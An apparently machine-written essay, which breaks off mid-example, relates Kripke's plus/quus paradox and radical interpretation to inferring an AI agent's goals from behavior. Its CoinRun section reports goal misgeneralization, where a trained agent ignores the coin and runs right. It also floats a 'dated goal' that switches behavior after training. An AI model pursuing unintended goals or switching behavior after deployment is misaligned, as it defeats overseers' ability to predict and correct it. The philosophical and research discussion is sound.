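# The rule-following paradox, radical interpretation and the problem of inferring goals from behavior

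## What it means to say that behavior fits any goal

A goal attribution is a claim that a system has a particular goal, made to explain or predict what the system does. If a mouse turns left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, most people will say that the mouse wants the cheese and expect it to turn again when the cheese moves. AI safety researchers would like to make such claims about trained systems, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that fails at its task. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field lacks an established method for attributing goals to AI agents.

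Inferring a system's goals from its behavior is difficult partly for a logical reason that has little to do with AI. Whatever the system does, its behavior fits some goal perfectly. Twentieth-century philosophers found similar difficulties in determining which rule a person is following and what a speaker believes, wants and means.

### Policies and utility functions

A policy specifies what a system would do in every situation it could meet. A situation includes everything that has happened up to that moment, as well as the date. Most of a policy is never observed. For example, a chess program has a reply to countless positions that no game will ever reach. If the system acts partly at random, its policy gives a probability for each action.

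A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history (a whole course of events from start to finish), with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. In the standard picture from economics, as described in *Math for AI safety* (2026), one starts with a utility function on histories and asks which policy has the highest expected utility. The agent's goal is whatever the utility function ranks highly. Someone who infers goals from behavior works backward from a policy, or usually a small piece of one, to a utility function.

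Some of the freedom in inferring a utility function from behavior is harmless. Adding a constant to the function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change how it ranks histories and gambles, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was warmer. The problem is that functions that rank histories differently can also fit the same behavior.

### The vacuity objection

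Let h₀ be the history that actually happens. Now define a utility function U:

U(h₀) = 1, and U(h) = 0 for every other history h.

The system's behavior led to h₀, and no history scores higher than 1, so the system maximized U. This argument applies to any system, including a chess champion and a stone on a hillside. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions an "agent" that does nothing. The vacuity objection is that goal attributions are empty because any behavior maximizes some utility function.

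The one-line version is slightly too simple for a world with chance in it, where the same policy could have led to a different history. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* repeats an older construction that scores actions instead. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 at every step, whatever happens by chance, and a different policy scores 0 wherever it departs from the first. But writing down this function requires the whole policy, whereas the simpler function requires only the events.

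Shah was answering people who argued from the coherence theorems that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be directed at goals. These results in decision theory show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. But if every policy maximizes the expected value of some function, then knowing that a machine does so gives no information about whether it is pursuing anything in the world. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates the construction with a creature that just twitches on the ground, and then argues that coherence still pushes systems toward having goals.

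The construction seems to prove something narrower than the vacuity objection claims. "This system maximizes some utility function" is indeed empty, but "This mouse wants the cheese" is not obviously so, since a mouse that kept walking away from cheese within its reach would be strong evidence against it. Whoever wrote down the function U copied it from the behavior, so U had to match that behavior and could not have helped anyone predict what the system would do next.

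Saying that behavior fits a goal becomes informative again once we limit what a utility function may reward. According to *A simple toy coherence theorem*, any policy is optimal for some values if those values may attach to each step, but optimality becomes a real constraint if they may attach only to the final state. Suppose a robot can reach either of two rooms from two different starting points, with no penalty for any route, and it goes to the kitchen from one and to the cellar from the other. No utility function that depends only on the final room, and ranks one room strictly above the other, makes both choices optimal. A goal attribution can therefore be false, but only if someone has first specified which utility functions count as goals, and it is not clear what should determine that.

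The same proviso applies to attempts to measure goals by prediction. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. They measure how much better than chance an observer predicts the system's actions by supposing that it optimizes a given utility function with some degree of competence. Suppose a mouse can go in two directions and the utility function rewards getting the cheese. The mouse scores 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, and 0.69, the maximum, if it always does. They also prove that a policy gets the maximum whenever it is the unique best policy for the given function, and any policy without randomness is the unique best policy for the version of Shah's function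 built from it. The stone therefore also gets the maximum if "do whatever the stone does" is one of the candidate goals.

### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a simple platform video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a numerical reward strengthens the behavior that earns it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few of them, but in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was placed at random in any accessible spot.

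The agent played as skillfully as before and avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its capabilities in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The experiment is several years old and the agent is tiny by current standards, but it makes a good running example because it is simple enough to see clearly what happened.

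Success rates can conceal this. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it still got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it on the way, so getting it in most levels doesn't show that an agent wants coins even some of the time. The small gap between the two agents may only reflect greater skill at staying alive.

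At least three goals fit everything the agent did in training:

- get the coin;
- reach the right-hand end of the level;
- get the coin until a certain date, and after that go to the wall.

As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, an agent with any of these goals would make the same moves and earn the same reward. The test counts against "get the coin", at least for an agent that can see the coin and reach it. Langosco and colleagues did not consider the dated goal, which is a contrivance of the sort philosophers use, but it is harder to rule out than it looks. If the date falls between training and testing, the dated goal predicts exactly what the researchers saw.

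They did test a more plausible alternative, that the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end, by building levels with an end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. This favors "move right" over "go to the wall". It also rules out the dated goal as worded above, but that goal fits again if reworded as "the coin until the date, then as far right as possible".

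More varied training rules out some of the rival goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2 percent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough to train an agent to find coins anywhere. Neither change rules out a goal that switches from coins to something else at a date after the last level played.

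### A finite record and a complete policy

A finite record of behavior leaves open both what an agent will do next and which goal its behavior serves. These questions are easy to confuse, but the second stays open even for someone who knows the agent's complete policy.

The complete policy would distinguish the dated goal, "the coin until the date", from "move right". It includes what the agent would have done before the date if the coin had been moved, and the two goals require different moves in that case. In practice nobody takes the dated goal seriously for this agent, since it acts on the pixels of a game screen that shows no date. But that reason comes from knowledge of the machine, not from the record of play.

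*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can predict an agent's decisions in new circumstances from its past behavior. In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what the system is trying to maximize and that it has learned the true effects of both treatments on its usual patients. The system then gets patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything observed so far, but the first treatment is best for the new patients under one model and the second is best under the other. Since the observer can't tell which model guides the system, they can't predict its choice from its past decisions. Bellot and colleagues also derive an exact condition under which the observer can rule out at least one decision in advance. This condition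 is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old data, but in the medical example the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Larger tests alone do not close the gap. If new cases follow the same patterns as the training cases, a good score on a sample is strong evidence about the rest, but *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) points out that a skeptic can ask what justifies that assumption.

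The clearest result about complete policies comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who already knows the whole policy and so has nothing left to learn by watching. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function (a utility function that scores individual steps) and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior, well or badly. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is one line long, because they can choose the planner that produces this policy whatever reward function it receives. Every ordinary pair also has a mirror image, in which the agent has the opposite reward function and a planner that reliably picks whatever is worst according to that function.

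The CoinRun agent's policy can therefore fit several explanations. The agent may want to reach the right-hand end and be good at getting there, or it may want to avoid that end and be very bad at avoiding it. The second explanation is implausible, but others are less so. Perhaps the agent wants the coin but is poor at noticing that the coin has moved, or believes that the coin is always at the far end.

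Current language models produce similar cases. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on a text grid. In one variant the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of the runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward it. The researchers call the key a distractor, meaning that the model's goal is the square and that it pursues the square imperfectly. Someone else could say that the model also values keys a little. More runs would make the percentages more exact but wouldn't favor either description. Experiments can identify a goal in principle if one assumes, among other things, that the agent sees everything relevant and that it maximizes its utility perfectly in every new environment the observer designs. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely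 to hold for agents built on language models.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, the choice between them may be underdetermined or indeterminate. It is underdetermined if the evidence doesn't settle which hypothesis is true, though one of them may be. For example, a sealed jar may hold 80 coins or 81, and a bad scale can't distinguish the two, but the jar still holds a definite number of coins. The choice is indeterminate if no fact makes one of the fitting hypotheses the true one. If a novelist never mentions how many coins are in a character's pocket, it is hard to see what could make 7 correct rather than 8, and reading the novel more carefully will not help.

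A finite record of behavior at least underdetermines the agent's goal. An observer who wrongly predicts what the CoinRun agent will do on the next level will find out when the agent gets there. It is less clear whether a complete policy underdetermines the goal or leaves it indeterminate. If something besides behavior, such as the workings of the network or the way it was trained, makes one goal the right one to attribute, then the policy only underdetermines the goal, and other kinds of evidence could help. If nothing does, the goal is indeterminate, and there is no answer to whether the agent "really" wants the coin or the right-hand end.

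Writers on AI do not always keep these apart. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) does, in a footnote saying that many similar attributions might predict equally well and, as a further possibility, that there may be no "ground truth" about which one a system has. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and hold that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. This reason alone seems too weak to support their conclusion. They ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, but the mouse's policy determines the answer, and an experimenter could find it by testing. To establish indeterminacy, one would have to show that no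 such test could settle some of these differences in specificity, and that nothing else about the mouse settles them.

The two philosophical problems resemble this one because they also start from behavior and find that many answers fit it. Saul Kripke argued that everything a person has ever done with the word "plus" fits infinitely many rules besides addition. W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how far a speaker's behavior determines what the speaker believes, wants and means, since many combinations of the three would fit that behavior. For rules and meanings, as for goals, this raises the question of whether the right answer is merely hard to find or doesn't exist.

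## The rule-following paradox

### The pupil who adds 2

In section 185 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to write out series of numbers. Given the order "+1", he writes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and given "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6. The teacher tests him on numbers up to 1000 and finds nothing wrong. Then she asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he doesn't understand. He thinks he has done what she wanted, and he may point to the earlier numbers and insist that he went on in the same way.

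Repeating the examples won't help the teacher, because they fit the pupil's rule as well as hers. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally takes "+2" as an order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to someone who responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip toward the wrist.

The teacher may reply that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. But she probably never thought about that step, and she certainly didn't think about writing 100036 after 100034. She could say instead that she meant him to write the next number but one after every number he wrote, and that all the particular steps follow from this. Wittgenstein answers that she and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence at any given step, since the pupil can interpret it in his own way too.

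Section 201 states the general problem. It seems that no rule could determine what to do, because any action agrees with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another. It then no longer makes sense to speak of agreement or conflict.

Crispin Wright (2012) finds two separate questions in these passages. A person can ask which rule she used to follow, or what a rule she already grasps requires of her now. The best-known version of the paradox is about the first question.

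### The skeptic's argument

That version comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and scholars still dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate, Boghossian (1989) says he has come to despair of finding a satisfactory interpretation of Wittgenstein, and judges Kripke's argument on its own merits.

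Suppose that a woman named Ruth has done many sums but has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, since there are infinitely many numbers and nobody lives forever.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have said 5, if she wants to use "plus" as she used it in the past. According to the skeptic, she never meant addition by "plus". She meant a different function, *quus*:

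x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every answer Ruth has ever given is correct for quus. Kripke admits that the skeptic's suggestion is wild, and that anyone who made it sincerely would be crazy. But it isn't logically impossible, so if it is false, there should be some fact about Ruth that makes it false. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Everything Ruth has done with "plus" fits both addition and quus.
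2. If she meant addition, some fact about her made it true that she meant addition and not quus.
3. No fact about her behavior or her mind does this.
4. So it was never true that she meant addition.
5. Nothing in the argument depends on Ruth, on the past or on arithmetic, so nobody ever means anything by any word.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke lets Ruth remember everything perfectly and gives her access to every fact about her mind and behavior that might be relevant. If she still can't find the fact that makes "plus" mean addition, he concludes that there isn't one. The skeptic therefore claims that her meaning is indeterminate, whereas her past answers alone would show only that it is underdetermined.

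The argument starts with Ruth's past because she and the skeptic need a language in which to argue, and she can't coherently doubt that "plus", as she uses it now, means plus. But today will soon be part of her past too, so if no fact settled what she meant yesterday, none settles what she means now.

Kripke makes two demands of any reply to the skeptic. It must identify the fact that makes it true that Ruth meant plus rather than quus, and it must show how that fact justifies her in answering 125. The fact therefore has to determine the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs she has never considered. It also has to make 125 more than an arbitrary response.

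Philosophers disagree about what the demand for justification requires. Some think it requires that Ruth's past meaning place her under an obligation to answer 125. Others think she must be able to consult the fact about what she meant and give it as her reason. On Boghossian's weaker reading, a meaningful word has conditions under which it is correct to use it, and we should be able to work out those conditions from whatever fact gives the word its meaning. Even this weaker requirement rules out a fact that is only about what Ruth will say, because people sometimes add incorrectly.

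### Facts that might settle what Ruth meant

Ruth's past answers can't refute the skeptic, since he designed quus to fit them. If she had added numbers up to a million, he would have made quus differ from addition only from a million and one on.

Ruth will probably object that she learned addition as a method, not as a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out one heap of marbles, counts out another, pushes them together and counts the result. This method covers 68 and 57, although she has never applied it to them. The skeptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two heaps and at least one of them had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. All her past counting fits this too. If she explains "count" in other words, he will reinterpret those words.

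In section 201, Wittgenstein uses "interpretation" to mean replacing one expression of a rule with another. The new expression could itself mean different things, so it would need interpreting too, which leads to a regress of interpretations. He writes in section 198 that an interpretation hangs in the air along with what it interprets.

The regress doesn't stop if Ruth gives herself the instructions silently. Kripke imagines her saying that the rule is engraved on her mind as on a slate, but the skeptic can reinterpret an engraved rule as easily as a written one. Boghossian argues that the skeptic has to extend the argument to thoughts. Many philosophers think that words get their meaning from their users' thoughts, and they could ignore an argument about words alone. But thoughts also have conditions of correctness. A belief is true only in some circumstances, and an intention or a desire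 is satisfied only by some outcomes. If no fact can settle which sums agree with "plus", it is hard to see what could settle which outcomes satisfy a desire.

Even if meaning plus has a distinctive feeling that Ruth knows by introspection, the feeling by itself contains no information about 68 and 57, and is just as compatible with answering 5. Such a feeling doesn't seem necessary for understanding either. Wittgenstein describes someone who suddenly says "Now I know how to go on", perhaps with a feeling of relief but with no formula in mind, and then continues the series correctly. He thinks that in some circumstances we would say this person did know how to go on. He also imagines someone who says the same thing and then gets stuck.

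A mental picture has more content than a feeling, but Ruth would still have to know how to apply it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers the suggestion that a person who hears "red" picks out the color whose image comes to mind, and asks how the person knows which color the image represents. Similarly, a picture of two heaps of marbles sliding together could illustrate quus just as well as addition.

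Appealing to simplicity looks more promising, since addition is a simpler hypothesis than quus and scientists regularly choose the simplest hypothesis that fits their data. But simplicity can guide a choice between hypotheses only if there is a fact for one of them to be right about. There is such a fact about the coins in the sealed jar, but the skeptic claims that there is none about Ruth. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025), a blog post that goes through Kripke's arguments, considers this objection more basic than the familiar complaint that people disagree about what is simple.

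Kripke and Wright add that Ruth doesn't infer what she means from the best explanation of her past answers. She just knows, and it would be mysterious how she could if her meaning depended on which hypothesis was simplest. A defender of simplicity can reply that simplicity is part of what makes it true that Ruth meant addition, not merely evidence for it. This answers the objection about the coins more easily than it answers Kripke and Wright's. David Lewis's proposal about natural properties is a version of this reply.

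Another proposal is that Ruth's mind grasps an abstract object. According to platonists about mathematics, the addition function exists whether or not anyone thinks about it, and it already has a value for every pair of numbers. Gottlob Frege, the German logician, held a similar view of meanings, which he called senses. Such an object would settle infinitely many cases. But if functions exist in this way, then quus exists too and also has a value for every pair. So some fact about Ruth must make it true that she grasped addition and not quus, and the skeptic can ask his original question about that fact. Wittgenstein compares the platonist's picture to rails that run invisibly to infinity, and asks how it would help us if all the steps really had been taken already.

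The strongest candidate is Ruth's dispositions, or what she would answer under given conditions, even if those conditions never occur. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125, a fact about her past that doesn't fit quus as defined above. Kripke discusses dispositions at greater length than any other candidate and rejects them too, but his reasons are more controversial and need separate discussion.

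Kripke rejects the conclusion that nobody ever means anything. He calls it "insane and intolerable" and says that it defeats itself, since people could not state it if it were true. He concedes that there is no fact about Ruth of the kind the skeptic wanted, but tries to avoid the conclusion by appealing to a community's agreement about how to use words.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

The paradox resembles two older problems about extrapolation, and *The Kripkenstein Paradox* (Yablo, 2011), a lecture handout, presents all three together. ("Kripkenstein" is the usual nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke reads him.) In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked why we should expect the future to resemble the past. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but it doesn't follow logically that the next one will be.

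Nelson Goodman, a twentieth-century American philosopher, pointed out that the future can resemble the past in many incompatible ways. Something is *grue* if it is green and first observed before a set time, say midnight tonight, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Because they have all been green, we infer that an emerald first observed tomorrow will be green. The same reasoning with "grue" would lead us to infer that it will be grue, and therefore blue. Goodman's riddle is to explain why "green" is suitable for such inferences and "grue" is not.

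Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. He was answering the natural objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a time and the definition of "green" doesn't. Let *bleen* mean blue if first observed before midnight, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first observed before midnight, and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a time.

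Hume and Goodman take the meaning of "green" for granted and ask what color to expect of future emeralds. Kripke's skeptic asks what makes it true that Ruth's word "green" means green and not grue. If tomorrow's emerald turns out to be green, we no longer need to infer its color from other emeralds, but we still don't know whether Ruth would be right to call it "green". If she has always meant grue by that word, she would be wrong. Similarly, someone who knew every answer Ruth will ever give could still ask whether those answers agree with what she meant.

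Kripke described his paradox as perhaps the most radical and original skeptical problem in philosophy so far. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* presents this as strange, because he also compared the paradox closely with the arguments of Hume, Goodman and others. The comparison does not seem to me to be the difficulty, because a new problem can have the same structure as an old one but a different subject.

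Kripke's problem is easy to confuse with Hume's in practice. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, which applies Kripke's argument to language models, distinguishes the two. But it also reports that models added numbers of the lengths seen in training almost perfectly and that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, and it presents this as what the problem of plus and quus predicts. Kripke's argument doesn't predict any mistakes. The skeptic's question would apply equally to a model that added correctly at every length anyone tried.

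### McDowell on interpretation

Some philosophers reply that the skeptic's question rests on a mistake. Immediately after stating the paradox in section 201, Wittgenstein says that it involves a misunderstanding, and that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". In *Wittgenstein on following a rule*, McDowell (1984) takes this to be the point of the whole passage. On his reading, Wittgenstein wants us to correct the misunderstanding, whereas Kripke reads him as accepting the paradox and looking for a way to live with it. *The Paradox in PU § 201* also reads Wittgenstein as rejecting the idea that understanding always needs an interpretation to connect an expression with its use.

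The regress depends on treating whatever is in Ruth's mind as if it were a mark on paper, which could mean anything until something else interprets it. Each interpretation is then another mark that needs interpreting, so the series never ends. If understanding a rule is not like having such a mark in one's mind, the regress doesn't begin. A walker who comes to a signpost usually just goes the way it points. In unusual circumstances she might wonder whether it has been turned around, but it doesn't follow that she settles such a doubt every time she reads a sign.

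McDowell then has to say what grasping a rule is, if it isn't interpreting one. One answer is that people have learned to react to signs in certain ways, much as someone who is drowning cries "Help!" McDowell thinks this answer overcorrects. If our talk of rules rests only on reactions, then no reaction is correct or incorrect, and meaning disappears again. He holds that notions such as "following the rule correctly" apply even at the most basic level.

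This seems to weaken one of the skeptic's arguments without answering his question. In discussing a similar reply by Barry Stroud, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the skeptic can drop talk of interpretation and still ask what makes 125, and not 5, the answer that agrees with what Ruth meant. McDowell can say that this question has no answer in more basic terms and doesn't need one. But then he is relying on facts about meaning that nothing else explains, and someone has to show that there can be such facts.

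### Boghossian on irreducible meaning

Boghossian argues that Kripke's argument by elimination supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kripke draws. If no fact about Ruth's answers, dispositions or feelings amounts to her meaning plus, then meaning plus is not the same thing as any of these. But she could still mean plus, because her meaning it could be a further fact that we can't restate in other terms. To rule this out, Kripke would have to show either that the only real facts are those we can describe without mentioning meaning, or that there is something inherently wrong with irreducible facts about meaning.

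Kripke considered whether meaning plus is a primitive state, and he called the suggestion desperate. He complained that such a state would be mysterious, because it has no particular feeling and yet Ruth is supposed to know that she is in it. He also doubted that any finite state of a finite mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation, since the state would have to settle infinitely many cases.

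Boghossian agrees that it is hard to explain how people know their own thoughts. But he would want something close to a proof that no explanation is possible before concluding that thoughts have no content, a conclusion that may not even be coherent. He says that Kripke's point about the finite state only repeats what everyone accepted at the start, that a thought with a general content applies to endlessly many cases. In his view, Kripke gives no independent reason to think that such a thought can't exist.

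Boghossian takes the content of thoughts to be irreducible. He thinks that words probably get their meanings from speakers' beliefs and intentions, in some complicated way that philosophers can hope to describe. He therefore avoids the odd claim that there is a separate primitive state for every word in the dictionary.

He admits one of the problems with his position. We ordinarily think that Ruth says 125 *because* she means plus. But if what she means is a fact beyond the physical facts about her brain, it is hard to explain how it affects the sounds she produces.

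Boghossian later found another difficulty. To follow a rule, we seem to have to infer what it requires in the present case. But making an inference is itself a way of following a rule, so it would require another inference, and so on. The philosopher Alexander Miller draws on McDowell to answer that someone with the right training applies the rule directly, without inference. If Miller is right, Boghossian's irreducible facts can help Ruth do a sum only when combined with McDowell's account of understanding.

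In a 2015 paper, Boghossian went further than he had in 1989, arguing that if there are definite facts about what people mean, all the other facts together do not fix them. Two people could then have exactly the same bodies, histories and dispositions, yet one could mean plus while the other meant a quus-like function that differs from plus only for numbers too large for any human to add. Each would mean something definite, but an observer who knew every other fact about both people could not work out which of them meant plus.

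## Radical interpretation and the trade-off between belief and desire

Boghossian described two people who differ only in what they mean. W. V. Quine denied that such a pair could exist. He held that a question about meaning has an answer only if the physical facts settle it, and he argued that they leave a great many such questions unsettled. His student Donald Davidson and then David Lewis took up the problem. They changed the evidence that an interpreter may use, and they required her to work out beliefs and desires as well as meanings.

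### Quine's translator

Quine set out the problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A translator meets a man whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests her guess by pointing to other things and asking "Gavagai?" He agrees when she points to another rabbit and disagrees when she points to an owl. (She must already have guessed which of his words mean yes and no.) According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the only evidence Quine allows her is what the man is disposed to agree or disagree with when his senses receive a given stimulation.

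These tests support her translation of the whole sentence but not of the word "gavagai". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit. A colleague who translated the sentence as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" would get the same answers. The translator might point to the ear, then to the tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she needs the man's word for "same" to ask this, and her colleague can translate that word as "belongs to the same rabbit as". If the man says yes, his answer fits both translations.

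Quine concludes that the choice between "rabbit" and "rabbit part" is indeterminate, not merely underdetermined. He thinks the only physical facts relevant to translation are facts about observable behavior, and these fit both translations, so neither is uniquely correct. He argued separately that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate too. Someone who rejects his restriction to behavior could accept everything he says about the two translators and still suspect that something in the man's brain makes one of them right.

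### Davidson's interpreter

In a 1973 paper, Davidson gave his interpreter the more ambitious task of building a theory that states the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences is true, for example that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. A language has infinitely many sentences, so the theory has to derive these conditions from a finite list of facts about words and the ways they combine. Her evidence is slightly richer than the translator's, because Davidson lets her know which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. She may know that the speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining near him, without knowing what the sentence means or what he believes.

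People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe about the world. An interpreter who knew one of these could work out the other, but she starts with neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely reasonable by her own standards, and then works out what the speaker's sentences mean.

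This still leaves the interpreter some freedom. Suppose a woman uses "blue" for emeralds and other things that most people call green. The interpreter can decide that she means green by "blue" and correctly believes that emeralds are green, or that she means blue by "blue" and wrongly believes that emeralds are blue. Davidson held that nothing in the world settles which interpretation is right, and that the interpreter need only choose one and keep to it. He thought the same about what words refer to. If "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. The rest of the language can be reinterpreted in similar ways without changing which sentences are true.

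Davidson did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison suits the Rome example, where both interpreters count the same sentences as true. It is less convincing for the emeralds, because one interpreter thinks the woman has made a mistake about their color and the other thinks she hasn't. Davidson would have to say that both interpreters describe one stable pattern of behavior, and that whether it contains a mistake depends on the description.

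In 1980 Davidson used decision theory to add desire to the account. A choice between two actions depends on how much the agent values their possible consequences and how likely she thinks they are. Belief therefore helps to explain both what people say and what they do. The interpreter's basic evidence is which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, and the interpreter has to work out the speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together from the pattern of these preferences. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson denies that we can reduce any of the three to the other two, or all of them to something behavioral or neurological.

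### Lewis's problem about Karl

In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) drops Quine's restriction to behavior. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, but nothing about his beliefs, desires and meanings. The physical facts include the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and how he would respond to conditions that never arise. We have to use these facts to work out what Karl believes and desires, as expressed in his language and in ours, and what his sentences mean.

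Lewis asks how, and how completely, the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone could find this out in practice. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. Boghossian denies this in his 2015 argument. If Lewis is right, any question about Karl's mind that the physical facts leave open has no determinate answer.

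But a list of physical facts doesn't mention beliefs, so something has to connect the two. Lewis finds the connection in common sense. Everyone has a rough theory of how people's beliefs, desires and words relate to what they perceive and do, and Lewis thinks that this theory defines belief and desire. An interpretation of Karl is correct if it makes him fit the theory well enough. Lewis keeps specialist scientific findings out of the theory, since adding them would change the subject. He proposes six principles:

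- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led.
- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, no alternative open to him has a higher expected utility.
- *Truthfulness*: Karl and the people he talks to share a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants to say it only when there is a lion, and he believes that they want the same.
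- *Generativity*: the meanings of Karl's sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- *Manifestation*: Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- *Triangle*: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought that Davidson, who had not yet added desire to his account, relied too much on language. Davidson starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and all the evidence he has received, treating speech as one more kind of behavior. He then asks what Karl's sentences mean. He suspects that Davidson's smaller problem has many solutions on its own, even if the full problem has a nearly unique one.

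Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. The truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what their parts mean, so he accepts the indeterminacy in Quine's rabbit example. He also accepts that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, perhaps because Karl is a compulsive thief with confused desires, and that several compromises may then be equally good. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the principles perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes or wants. He has no proof of this, but he writes that if you prove the known constraints allow it, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

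This position is hard to argue with, because Lewis can treat any counterexample as a reason to look for another principle. But he can add only principles that common sense already contains, and a critic could reply that there are none left to add.

Lewis later decided that he had concentrated too much on Karl as an individual. In a postscript in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of the role that state normally plays in calculators of that model. It still stores that number in a calculator where a defect has changed its role. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in a state that plays the role of this desire in most human beings, even if nothing in his own behavior suggests it. If several ways of interpreting human beings are equally good but disagree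 about Karl, his attitudes are indeterminate to that extent.

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues that many philosophers misread Lewis because they rely on the 1974 paper, which Lewis later called "too behaviouristic". On Elliott's reading, Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behavior, not just a convenient way to summarize it.

### The umbrella

An action is evidence about belief and desire only in combination. Suppose Karl is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, and let p be the probability that he gives to rain. The umbrella benefits him if it rains and is a nuisance if it doesn't. If he maximizes expected utility, he takes it when

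p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost.

Here are two ways of filling in the numbers:

| | p | Benefit if it rains | Cost if it stays dry | p × benefit | (1 − p) × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful Karl | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Gloomy Karl | 0.6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2.8 |

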